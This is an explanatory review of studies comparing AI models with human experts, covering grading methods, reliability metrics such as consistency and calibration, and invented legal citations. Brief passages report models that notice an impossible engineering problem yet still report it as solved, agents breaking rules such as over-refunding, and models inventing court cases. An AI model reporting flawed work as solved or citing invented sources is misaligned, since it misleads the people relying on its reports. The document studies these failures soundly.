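Two models could each win or tie 74 out of 100 comparisons with a professional's work and still differ in how serious their failures are. The first model's 26 losing pieces might all be usable but a little plainer than the professional's, while five of the second model's would harm a client. A firm could use the first model with light checking, but it would be unwise to do the same with the second.

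Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the professional's | About 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Better than the professional's after all | About 23% |

If GPT-5 lost about 60 of 100 comparisons, these shares imply that about 17 pieces of its work were unfit for use, including roughly two that were catastrophic. The experts rated only the model's losses, so there is no figure for how often the professionals' work was dangerous. The rise to 74 per cent also doesn't show whether catastrophic failures have become rarer, because a model could gain all those extra wins by improving work that was already acceptable.

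Much of the gap in 2025 had little to do with expertise. Models lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions, for example by leaving out a requested document. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. Graders cited factual errors in 2 to 3 per cent of each model's work, but that counts only the errors they noticed and mentioned.

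The researchers also calculated how much time a professional would save by reviewing GPT-5's attempt and redoing the task whenever the attempt wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

Doing a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. If she reviews the model's work first and does the task herself when that work is not good enough, a win rate of 39 per cent gives an average of about 360 minutes, including a few for the model, which saves about 11 per cent of her time. A win rate of 74 per cent gives about 220 minutes, a little over half the time she would take without the model. The calculation assumes that she always recognises bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

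Two other results relate to the complaint that models miss context. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. The ordinary GDPval tasks supply this information, but in a real office, finding out what the client wants is often part of the job. The test also excludes work that depends on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge.

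### Questions for European executives

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with much less favourable results. Forty-seven business experts wrote its 413 questions, based on cases they had worked on. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain has to recommend one of three expansion plans to the board. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain.

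Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They marked the checklist, scored five qualities from 1 to 5 (including reasoning and knowledge of local rules), and ranked the answers. An answer *solved* the question if it met at least 60 per cent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 across the five qualities. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

The best of the six models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3 per cent and Mistral Large, in last place, 18.4 per cent. The experts' own answers solved 92.4 per cent.

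These headline figures cover different sets of questions, because the experts answered only 33 of the 413. Fable 5 solved 39.4 per cent of those 33, so it trails the experts by 53 points on the same questions, which is wider than the 36-point gap between the headline figures.

However, the way the questions were chosen favours the experts. Before accepting a question, the researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it five times while another model marked the answers against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60 per cent of the checklist on average, the question's writer had to revise the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. The test therefore leaves out questions that models answer well, and the researchers applied no similar filter for questions that people find easy.

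The experts who wrote the 33 answers had written the checklists too, so they knew what the graders would look for. The grocery question asks for a one-page memo that recommends a plan. Its checklist requires each year's spending by component over the five years, and the change in the whole group's labour costs. The question doesn't ask for either. One model's memo rejected two of the plans for clear financial reasons and recommended the third, but it met only about two of the eight criteria. A capable executive who hadn't seen the checklist might also have failed.

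The graders' rankings depend less on the checklist and also favour the experts. On the 33 questions, graders ranked the expert's answer first 74 per cent of the time and Fable 5's 9 per cent. Marking the checklist just beforehand may have influenced them, but a preference this strong probably reflects a real difference in quality. The scores for the five qualities were much closer, at 4.33 for the experts and 4.04 for Fable 5.

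Graders often disagreed about the order of the answers. Arnal and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which takes every possible pair of answers and checks whether two graders put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between graders, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. Six answers make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.34 means two graders agreed on which answer was better in about 10 pairs and disagreed in about 5.

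Differences between graders make it hard to tell whether one particular answer was good. They matter less for the overall ranking of models, because they largely cancel out over 413 questions. The ten strictest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same order. The solve rates are less reliable than the ranking. Fable 5 met 61.9 per cent of the checklist items on average, close to the pass mark of 60, so a slightly different pass mark could change its solve rate considerably.

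All five authors work for Sovrano AI, an AI company. The company paid its contributors a stipend based on early-career salaries, which leaves some doubt about how senior the experts were. EuroExec is good evidence that current models still miss things that people with relevant experience consider essential, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap would be on an executive's ordinary questions.

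### Law professors judge their peers

Models did far better in a study of first-year contract law, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen American law professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about what a case had decided, and others were about how the law would apply to new facts or whether a rule was good policy. The professors answered a selection of the questions, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that had access to the course textbook.

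The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing which of two answers they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers, and they had to choose even if the two seemed equal. They preferred the model's answer to a colleague's 75.33 per cent of the time. This is a stronger result than an equal win-or-tie rate, which would count every tie in the model's favour. All sixteen professors preferred the models overall, though one chose them only 56 per cent of the time.

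Professors could also mark an answer as harmful to a student's learning. They did so for 3.53 per cent of the models' answers and 12.06 per cent of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1 per cent to almost 40 per cent, so how much safer a student would be with a model depends heavily on which professor it replaced.

The researchers asked the professors to spend about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. They told the models to keep their answers about as long as the professors', usually 50 to 108 words, so that the models couldn't win just by writing more. These conditions are realistic for a question after class, but they are a poor guide to how a model would compare with a lawyer who has a day to prepare an opinion. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and they appear to be co-authors of the paper, though blind grading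 limits how much that could matter.

The models won about as often on questions of judgement as on questions of fact. Gemini, for example, won 74 per cent of comparisons on new sets of facts and 77 per cent on cases and statutes. This suggests that models can apply law and not just recite it, at least in short answers to first-year questions.

A test of another country's law, graded differently, gave worse results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. When models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness against an expert's reference answer.

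A score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45 per cent of the answers were right, because an answer can be partly correct. Manrique and colleagues also found that models whose answers were more relevant to the question tended to be less correct. This is a risk in blind comparisons, because a grader with little time may choose the answer that sounds more helpful. Law professors judging a subject they teach are less likely than students to make that mistake.

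### How much experts agree

Expert grading is only as reliable as the experts' agreement with each other. In GDPval, two graders of the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time, close to the two-thirds implied by EuroExec's tau of 0.34. When one professional says that a model's report is worse than a colleague's, another might well say the opposite.

The choice of statistic can make the same experts look united or divided. For Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, three experts answered multiple-choice questions about each of 24 scientific papers. At least two of the three agreed 92 per cent of the time. But *Krippendorff's alpha*, a standard measure that allows for agreement by chance, was only 0.34:

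alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because if three people pick at random from four options, at least two of them will match 62.5 per cent of the time. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers fall into one category, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. Kokkas and colleagues decided that alpha didn't reflect the broader pattern and devised their own measures. Their argument was reasonable, since all three experts agreed on most of the questions, but it is safer to choose a measure before seeing the results.

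Graders sometimes disagree because they are careless, which training or a clearer rubric can reduce, but they can also disagree about the profession's standards. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essays from the Thai bar exam. They all agreed where the rules covered every aspect of the marking. When the rules left the quality of reasoning to the examiner, the three examiners split between two sensible readings, and 22 of the 26 models graded as the majority did.

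Averaging the marks would have hidden the split. A law firm that finds a similar split should report both results, because a model's answer that satisfies two partners and alarms the third may reveal a question the firm hasn't settled.

### Using a model as the grader

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model do it. How well this works depends largely on whether the grader has a correct answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded legal answers against the official answer and agreed with human graders 88.3 per cent of the time. Most of its errors came from grading too strictly, such as failing a correct answer that lacked detail.

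Without a reference answer, agreement is lower and less predictable:

| Study | Two experts agree | Model and expert agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics and mental health (2024) | 73% | 60–64% |
| GDPval (2025) | 71% | 66% |
| AI-written research reports (2026) | 58% | 68% |

The dietetics and mental health figures come from *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), and the research report figures come from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). The most recent result is the most favourable to models, but it is based on only ten pairs of reports, and the three studies used different tasks, so they can't show that model graders have improved.

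*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, also found that models can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. It compared a group of model graders with each of three legal experts in turn on a sample of 50 answers. The models came closer than the expert to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 answers, depending on the expert. One explanation is that every expert has personal quirks, and a grader without them will be closer to the average.

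In EuroExec, a model grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, also agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other. But it exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where people gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where people gave 3.04. This suggests that the agreement may come from a general ranking of the models, since a grader that always put Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last would agree with most people fairly often without assessing any particular answer.

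Models may also favour work like their own. OpenAI based its GDPval grader on GPT-5, and the grader agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's more capable models. Salinas and colleagues avoided this problem by using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the grader, because they weren't ranking any Meta models. They first checked that it matched the professors' majority choices. Llama ranked every model above the average professor, with Claude Opus 4.7 on top. It also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the researchers warn against relying on the exact order of models that are close together.

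A model grader is a reasonable way to rank many models cheaply, provided experts have checked a sample of its marks. In the Colombian study, a model grader and blind human graders produced much the same ranking. But none of these studies shows that a model grader can safely decide whether a single piece of advice is good enough to send to a client.

### Reading specialist material

Scientists who complain that models miss nuance are often thinking of the literature of their own field. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026) tested this complaint in physics. Their Cornell-led study, *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, put 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors to six AI systems. These materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and physicists still disagree about why. Experts in the field graded the answers for balance between competing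 views, completeness, brevity and evidence.

The two systems that searched a library of about 1,700 papers chosen by experts did best, particularly on completeness and evidence, though all six systems had serious weaknesses. A physicist who gets a shallow answer should therefore try giving the model the right papers before concluding that it can't follow the field. In the law professors' study, by contrast, NotebookLM had the textbook but did no better than plain Gemini, even on questions that the textbook answered. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already have known basic contract law well enough.

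Kokkas and colleagues tested whether models could appraise individual papers, using 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer, on which the evidence conflicts. Experts and four models used the same form to judge how reliable each paper was and whether it met various criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The researchers then added each model to the group of experts. If the model judged papers as an expert would, agreement within the group should stay the same or rise.

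Adding GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change overall agreement, but adding either of two Gemini 2.5 models lowered it because they too often rated papers as meeting the criteria. A user who trusted the Gemini ratings would think the case against the virus was stronger than the experts judged it to be.

"Indistinguishable from experts" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the study used only 24 papers and could have missed a modest difference. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which makes it easier for a model to look like one of them. GPT-5 graded the written answers, including its own. The researchers thought this would matter little because GPT-5 scored how much two answers overlapped, not which was better.

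People checked the written answers for invented or distorted claims and found none in 75 answers from GPT-5 or from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but seven from GPT-5 Nano. This is a good result on one of the experts' main complaints. The models were weaker on research methods, where they often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors. GPT-5 would work well for a reader who wants a summary of a paper's claims, but it would be less useful to a reviewer who has to decide whether to believe them. Kokkas and colleagues published a correction 12 days after the article, and anyone who plans to use the exact figures should read it.

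Aid agencies interview people in refugee camps and sort what they say into categories such as food, medical treatment and physical safety. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 models sort 150 interviews and compared the results with categories that experienced human coders had assigned. Several models were about as reliable as the human coders, especially when reasoning was turned on and each category was clearly defined.

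Models varied in how well they identified discrimination, threats to physical safety, and needs that people expressed indirectly. An overall agreement score can hide this, because missing a request for clothing lowers it as much as missing a sign that a woman is afraid to walk to the toilets at night. Marston and colleagues recommend concentrating human checks on the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

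To protect refugees' privacy, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the interviews instead of using real ones. They revised the process nine times, until people with field experience found the results realistic, and deliberately included many indirect and rambling answers. Text written by a model may still be easier for other models to interpret than a translated conversation with a frightened person. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and its lead organisation, KoboToolbox, offers AI tools for this kind of work.

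### Why the verdicts differ

The three largest comparisons with human work differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Human work for comparison | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's finished work, typically about seven hours | Blind choice, ties allowed | Best model won or tied 47.6% in 2025 and about 74% in 2026 |
| Law professors | About three minutes' writing, without research | Blind choice, no ties | Models won about 75% |
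| EuroExec | Ideal answers by the people who wrote the checklists | Checklist, scores and ranking | On the same 33 questions, experts solved 92.4% and the best model 39.4% |

Model age can't explain the disagreement, because EuroExec tested newer models than the law professors did and reached the least favourable verdict. Missing context is also an unlikely explanation, since GDPval and EuroExec both gave models the information they needed. Task length matters within GDPval, but models did about as well on GDPval in 2026 as on the professors' three-minute answers.

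The difference in results is not only due to EuroExec using a pass mark while the other studies asked which answer was better. EuroExec's graders also ranked the answers. They put the expert first about 74 per cent of the time, so no single model can have beaten the expert in more than about 26 per cent of those rankings. The models therefore did much worse than in GDPval even on a similar measure.

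The most likely explanations are the choice of questions and the human baseline. EuroExec rewrote its questions until a model did badly, then compared models with people who knew the checklist. The law professors' study favored the models by comparing them with experts who had three minutes and no books. GDPval falls between the two because it used professionals' full-length work but gave unusually clear instructions.

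A fairer test would use an office's ordinary questions, including the easy ones. Experts who hadn't seen the checklist would answer them in the time they normally have. Graders would then choose between the answers, say whether each was good enough to use, and rate how much harm the bad ones could do.

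## Measuring reliability separately from average accuracy

Most evaluations report an average, such as the share of a model's advice letters that were good enough to send. A solicitor who has to sign the letters also needs to know whether the model could do worse on the same case tomorrow, whether rephrasing the request could change its advice, and whether there would be any sign that something was wrong.

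Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised a way to measure these problems separately from accuracy. They designed it for *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The method's four dimensions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long tested more than average performance.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
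|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Its results, the steps it takes and the cost of each run |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Accuracy after rewording, tool failures or changes of data format, as a share of its ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence compared with results |
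| Safety | How much harm can its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how seriously |

### Two models that are right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose that two models each get 80 per cent of tasks right. Model A always succeeds on the same 80 per cent and always fails on the rest. Model B has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, every time. The Princeton formula for comparing them is:

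outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For Model B, every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs on a random task | 80% | About 33% |

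Model A is easier for an expert to supervise than Model B, as long as she can find out which tasks Model A fails, because she can then concentrate her checks on those tasks instead of checking everything.

But if she doesn't know where Model A fails, running it again won't help, because it will give the same wrong result. Model B's mistakes tend to show up as disagreements between runs, and the majority answer from five runs would be right about 94 per cent of the time. This only works for answers that are easy to compare, such as a date, because two letters of advice will always differ somewhat.

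The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, Model B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because small samples make success rates look more extreme than they are. A model that succeeded half the time at random would score 0.2 instead of 0.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) used a simpler test of consistency on research-level physics, counting a problem as solved only if a model got it right in at least four runs out of five. GPT-5 was the only model that solved any of the full problems by this standard. Part of the drop from average accuracy comes from the standard itself, since a model with an even chance of solving a problem on each run would meet it only 19 per cent of the time. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the test needs repeating.

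### Confidence and severe errors

To measure predictability, the Princeton researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A second measure, the *Brier score*, looks at each answer separately:

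Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better. In this version, higher is better.) The two measures can disagree, as three invented models show. Each gets 80 answers out of 100 right:

| The model's stated confidence | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.90 | 0.83 |
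| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 95% when it is right, 30% when it is wrong | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The second model has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help an expert decide which answers to check. The third is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. The paper calls this ability to separate successes from failures *discrimination* and measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

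Inconsistency also limits predictability. If Model B's failures are random, it can do no better than assign 80 per cent confidence to every answer, whereas Model A could in principle learn to recognise the tasks it fails.

The Brier score still depends partly on accuracy. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always reports 95 per cent confidence scores about 0.95, even though its confidence is no more informative than the second model's.

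For safety, the formula is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation is a broken rule, such as refunding too much money. Minor ones count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and severe ones as 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on each of those three dimensions and does something disastrous in one task out of 100. Its safety score would be 0.99, and including it would raise the overall score from 0.70 to 0.77. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't make up for.

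Four minor violations in 100 tasks also produce a safety score of 0.99, so a hospital or bank should look at the number of severe violations as well as the score.

### Small gains over 24 months

The Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. GAIA has 165 questions that require the agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Each model did every task five times.

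Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and scarcely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench is easier to handle consistently because the agent has a limited set of actions, while the open web offers many more ways to go wrong. The separate measures moved quite differently:

| Measure | Change in newer models | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
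| Outcome consistency | Little, and still low | Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Coping with tool failures and new data formats | Little room to improve | Most models were close to the maximum |
| Coping with rewording | Modest improvement | Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA |
| Calibration | Clear improvement | Claude models did best, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA |
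| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA | On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence ratings of much use for choosing what to check |
| Safety on τ-bench | Far fewer violations | The most capable model from each developer broke the fewest rules |

The complaint that models can't identify their own errors is therefore only partly out of date. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on open-ended tasks they are no better at picking out their wrong answers, which is what a busy expert needs.

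Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This might not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

The small overall gain understates some of the progress. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. The overall score also leaves out safety, which improved a great deal, though the safety results depend on the judgement of an older model, GPT-4o. A company worried mainly about agents breaking its rules would have good reason to prefer a newer model.

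The overall score can also make a weak model look better than it is. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists one agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy and another with 52.8 per cent:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 52.8% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.73 |

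The second agent is three times as accurate, but its overall reliability is only slightly higher. An agent that nearly always fails does so consistently, and it has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The overall score is therefore most useful for comparing models that are about equally accurate.

Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and τ-bench contributed 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes an earlier draft, which covered 14 models and also reported modest gains. Readers then found a mistake in the draft's calculation of outcome consistency. The published version corrects the mistake and reaches much the same conclusion, but its figures are the ones to quote.

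Rabanser and colleagues also accept that some users don't want consistency. A novelist who asks for plot ideas five times would be disappointed to get the same ones each time.

### Small changes to the instructions

Psychologists distinguish between giving people the same test twice and giving them two versions of a test that should produce the same score. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. The distinction matters to experts because they rarely type the same request twice.

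IFEval++, the benchmark from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tests the second kind of reliability with 541 sets of ten related prompts. One original prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. One variation rewords it, another changes the length to around 450 words, and a third adds a harmless request about paragraph spacing. Some changes go beyond rewording, but a person who could follow the original prompt could also follow the variations.

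GPT-5 followed 95.9 per cent of the original instructions and passed all ten prompts in about 78 per cent of the sets, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent. The drop for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 54.7 per cent. This is good evidence that newer models are less affected by small changes, at least when the instructions are simple enough for a program to check.

GPT-5's failures also seem to be concentrated in certain sets. If it had a 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt and its failures fell at random, it would pass all ten only about 66 per cent of the time. The higher figure suggests that it repeatedly has trouble with the same kinds of instruction, which makes it a little more like Model A than Model B. (The comparison assumes that the variations are about as hard as the originals.)

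Choosing a model by its ordinary score could still be a mistake. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original benchmark but 7th on the ten-prompt measure. Users can also improve reliability without changing models by having the model write several answers and keeping one that passes an automated check. This way, a small model, Qwen3-4B, overtook the strongest open model in the study. The method doesn't work for legal advice, because a program can't check it.

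### Twenty attempts at one data analysis

Two models with the same number of wrong answers can make errors of very different sizes. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of a model's errors on a task from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each entrant had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The treatment wasn't assigned at random, so the program had to allow for other differences between treated and untreated people. The organisers had simulated the treatments and results, so they knew the true effects.

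The researchers gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions as the entrants in the original competition and had it write 20 separate programs. They compared these programs with the work of statisticians with PhDs, including the competition's nine expert entries.

| Result | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, but made catastrophic errors | 5 |
| Ran, but did clearly worse than the experts | 4 |
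| Did about as well as middle-ranking entries | 8 |

The researchers measured error in standard deviations of the outcome, a unit in which an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The five catastrophic programs had typical errors of about 3; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; and 219 billion. None of the 20 programs matched the best human entries. The experts' results were also much more alike, even though the experts used many different methods.

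Of the 17 programs that ran, nine tried to build a weighting method from scratch, and five of those failed catastrophically. The other eight used an existing software package, and none of them failed catastrophically. A statistician who uses the model could therefore avoid much of the danger by telling it to use an established package.

Perrett and colleagues object that better instructions of this kind would reflect the expertise of the person who wrote them. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can replace a statistician, but it matters less to a statistician who wants to use a model, because she already has that expertise.

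Nearly all the programs, including the eight good ones, gave "95 per cent" ranges that contained the right answer less than 95 per cent of the time, so their results looked more certain than they were. This fault may be more dangerous than the largest errors, such as estimates in the billions, which most people would notice. Many human entries had the same fault, though usually to a lesser degree.

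The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model. People chose whether to enter the competition, and a team whose program didn't run would presumably have fixed it before entering. The study counted everything the model wrote. It also tested only one model on one task, so it can't show whether newer models make fewer catastrophic errors, but it suggests that one good result from Codex 5.2 would have been a poor guide to the next.

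### Why another study found clearer gains

In a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models under the same conditions and found that newer models were more consistent on five of six benchmarks. This seems to contradict the Princeton study.

One reason for the difference is that the two teams measured different things. McFadyen and colleagues counted only tasks that a model had solved at least twice, and asked how often it succeeded on them. The Princeton formula covers every task, and a task that the model always fails counts as perfectly consistent. An invented example with 100 tasks and five runs of each shows how the measures can move in opposite directions:

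| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easier tasks | 4 successes in 5 | 5 successes in 5 |
| 40 harder tasks | 0 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| 10 hardest tasks | 0 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 74% |
| Success rate on tasks solved at least twice | 80% | 82% |
| Outcome consistency (Princeton) | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The newer model does better on the easier and harder tasks and no worse on the hardest, but its outcome consistency is lower because it now solves the 40 harder tasks some of the time instead of never. People who use it only for the 50 easier tasks benefit greatly, but those who start giving it the 40 harder ones have to check every answer to them.

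The British study also gave models much more room to recover from mistakes. It allowed 5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and gave credit if any of many answers was right. The Princeton study gave agents five minutes for each τ-bench task and ten for each GAIA task. A model with a 60 per cent chance of getting an answer right will succeed about 94 per cent of the time if it has three independent tries, but an airline agent that refunds the wrong customer can't fix the mistake by submitting another answer.

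The choice of models also differed. McFadyen and colleagues mainly compared successive versions of similar models, such as Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. The Princeton team's Anthropic models begin with two small ones, Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku, and end with two large ones, Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The Princeton study also found that larger models are often less consistent, so the increase in size could hide an improvement between generations.

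Another result from the British study supports its conclusion. The researchers compared spending the whole token budget on one long attempt with splitting it among ten shorter ones and counting any success. Starting again helps most when a model's results vary a lot. Newer models tended to gain less from it on all five main benchmarks, which may mean their results vary less. But they may also be better at using a long attempt, and the trend is based on only six models. Reliability was again weakest in health, where splitting the budget raised the average success rate on HealthBench from 50 to 78 per cent.

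The two findings are therefore compatible. Newer models succeed more often on programming and maths problems they are capable of solving, especially when they can try again. There is much less evidence that they behave more consistently across everything a user might ask, particularly on open-ended work where the user relies on the first answer. The British team ran each task at least five times, so applying the Princeton formula to its data would show how much of the difference between the findings comes from how each defines reliability.

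### Newer models and harsher tests

Most models handled the Princeton study's tool failures and format changes so well that those tests may have been too easy. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks with and without hazards in the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent when hazards were present. On the Princeton scale, this would be a robustness score of about 0.5.

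Astra ranked fifth without hazards but first with them, which is encouraging for people who expect the newest models to be more robust. A buyer who looked only at the scores without hazards would have passed over the model that performed best with them.

Running the models again would not have fixed most failures. The researchers separated tasks that a model no longer solved in any attempt once hazards were added from those it solved only sometimes. The first kind accounted for more of the lost accuracy in all 13 models that had four attempts per task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of tasks in a single attempt without hazards, but with hazards it solved only 44 per cent in at least one of four attempts.

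Inconsistency also remains a problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, but every time on only 12. Any of those 24 could have counted as a success in a single run, but the model failed half of them at least once.

Measurements of reliability can themselves be unreliable. The same study repeated 50 of the 87 tasks under the same settings. Results had varied on 25 per cent of tasks in the first round. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 should have varied in the second, but 23 did.

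Comparisons between generations have the same problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5, on 30 pairs of engineering problems. One problem in each pair was flawed, and the model should have rejected it. When the researchers repeated the test about a day later, only one of the two differences between versions appeared again.

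Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 got nearly the same results as before, but Opus 5 rejected fewer of the flawed problems, and the drop was larger than the variation between its three earlier runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results normally vary more than they did in those runs. An organisation choosing between two versions should therefore repeat the whole comparison on another day, even if it has run each task several times.

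## Testing for invented sources and unwarranted answers in legal work

The complaint that language models invent sources is best documented in law. Court filings are usually public and name the cases they rely on, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check them.

### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a solicitor asks a model for a case showing that a landlord must pay for a hotel while the heating is off. The answer could fail in three ways, and each needs a different test:

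| Failure | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The case does not exist | Look up every citation in a database |
| Misused case | The case is real, but it concerns a leaking roof and never mentions hotels | Have a lawyer read the judgment |
| Unwarranted answer | No case supports the point, but the model offers the nearest one it has | Ask questions that have no right answer, and count how often the model declines |

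An unwarranted answer often looks like a misused case once somebody reads the judgment, but the two need different remedies. A model that knew more housing law might stop confusing cases about roofs with cases about hotels, but if no suitable case exists, the only good answer is to say so.

A firm that only looks up citations would catch invented cases but miss most other errors. A new model that invents fewer cases than the old one has not necessarily improved on the other two kinds of error.

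### From *Mata v. Avianca* to "hallucination-free" software

Invented sources became a famous problem in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief that ChatGPT had largely written. *Hallucinating Law* (2024), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recounts how the judge found the brief full of "bogus judicial decisions" with bogus quotations. The article also describes a study that put more than 200,000 legal questions to each of three general-purpose models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The questions ranged from who wrote a judgment to whether two cases conflict, and the models gave false answers at least 58 per cent of the time.

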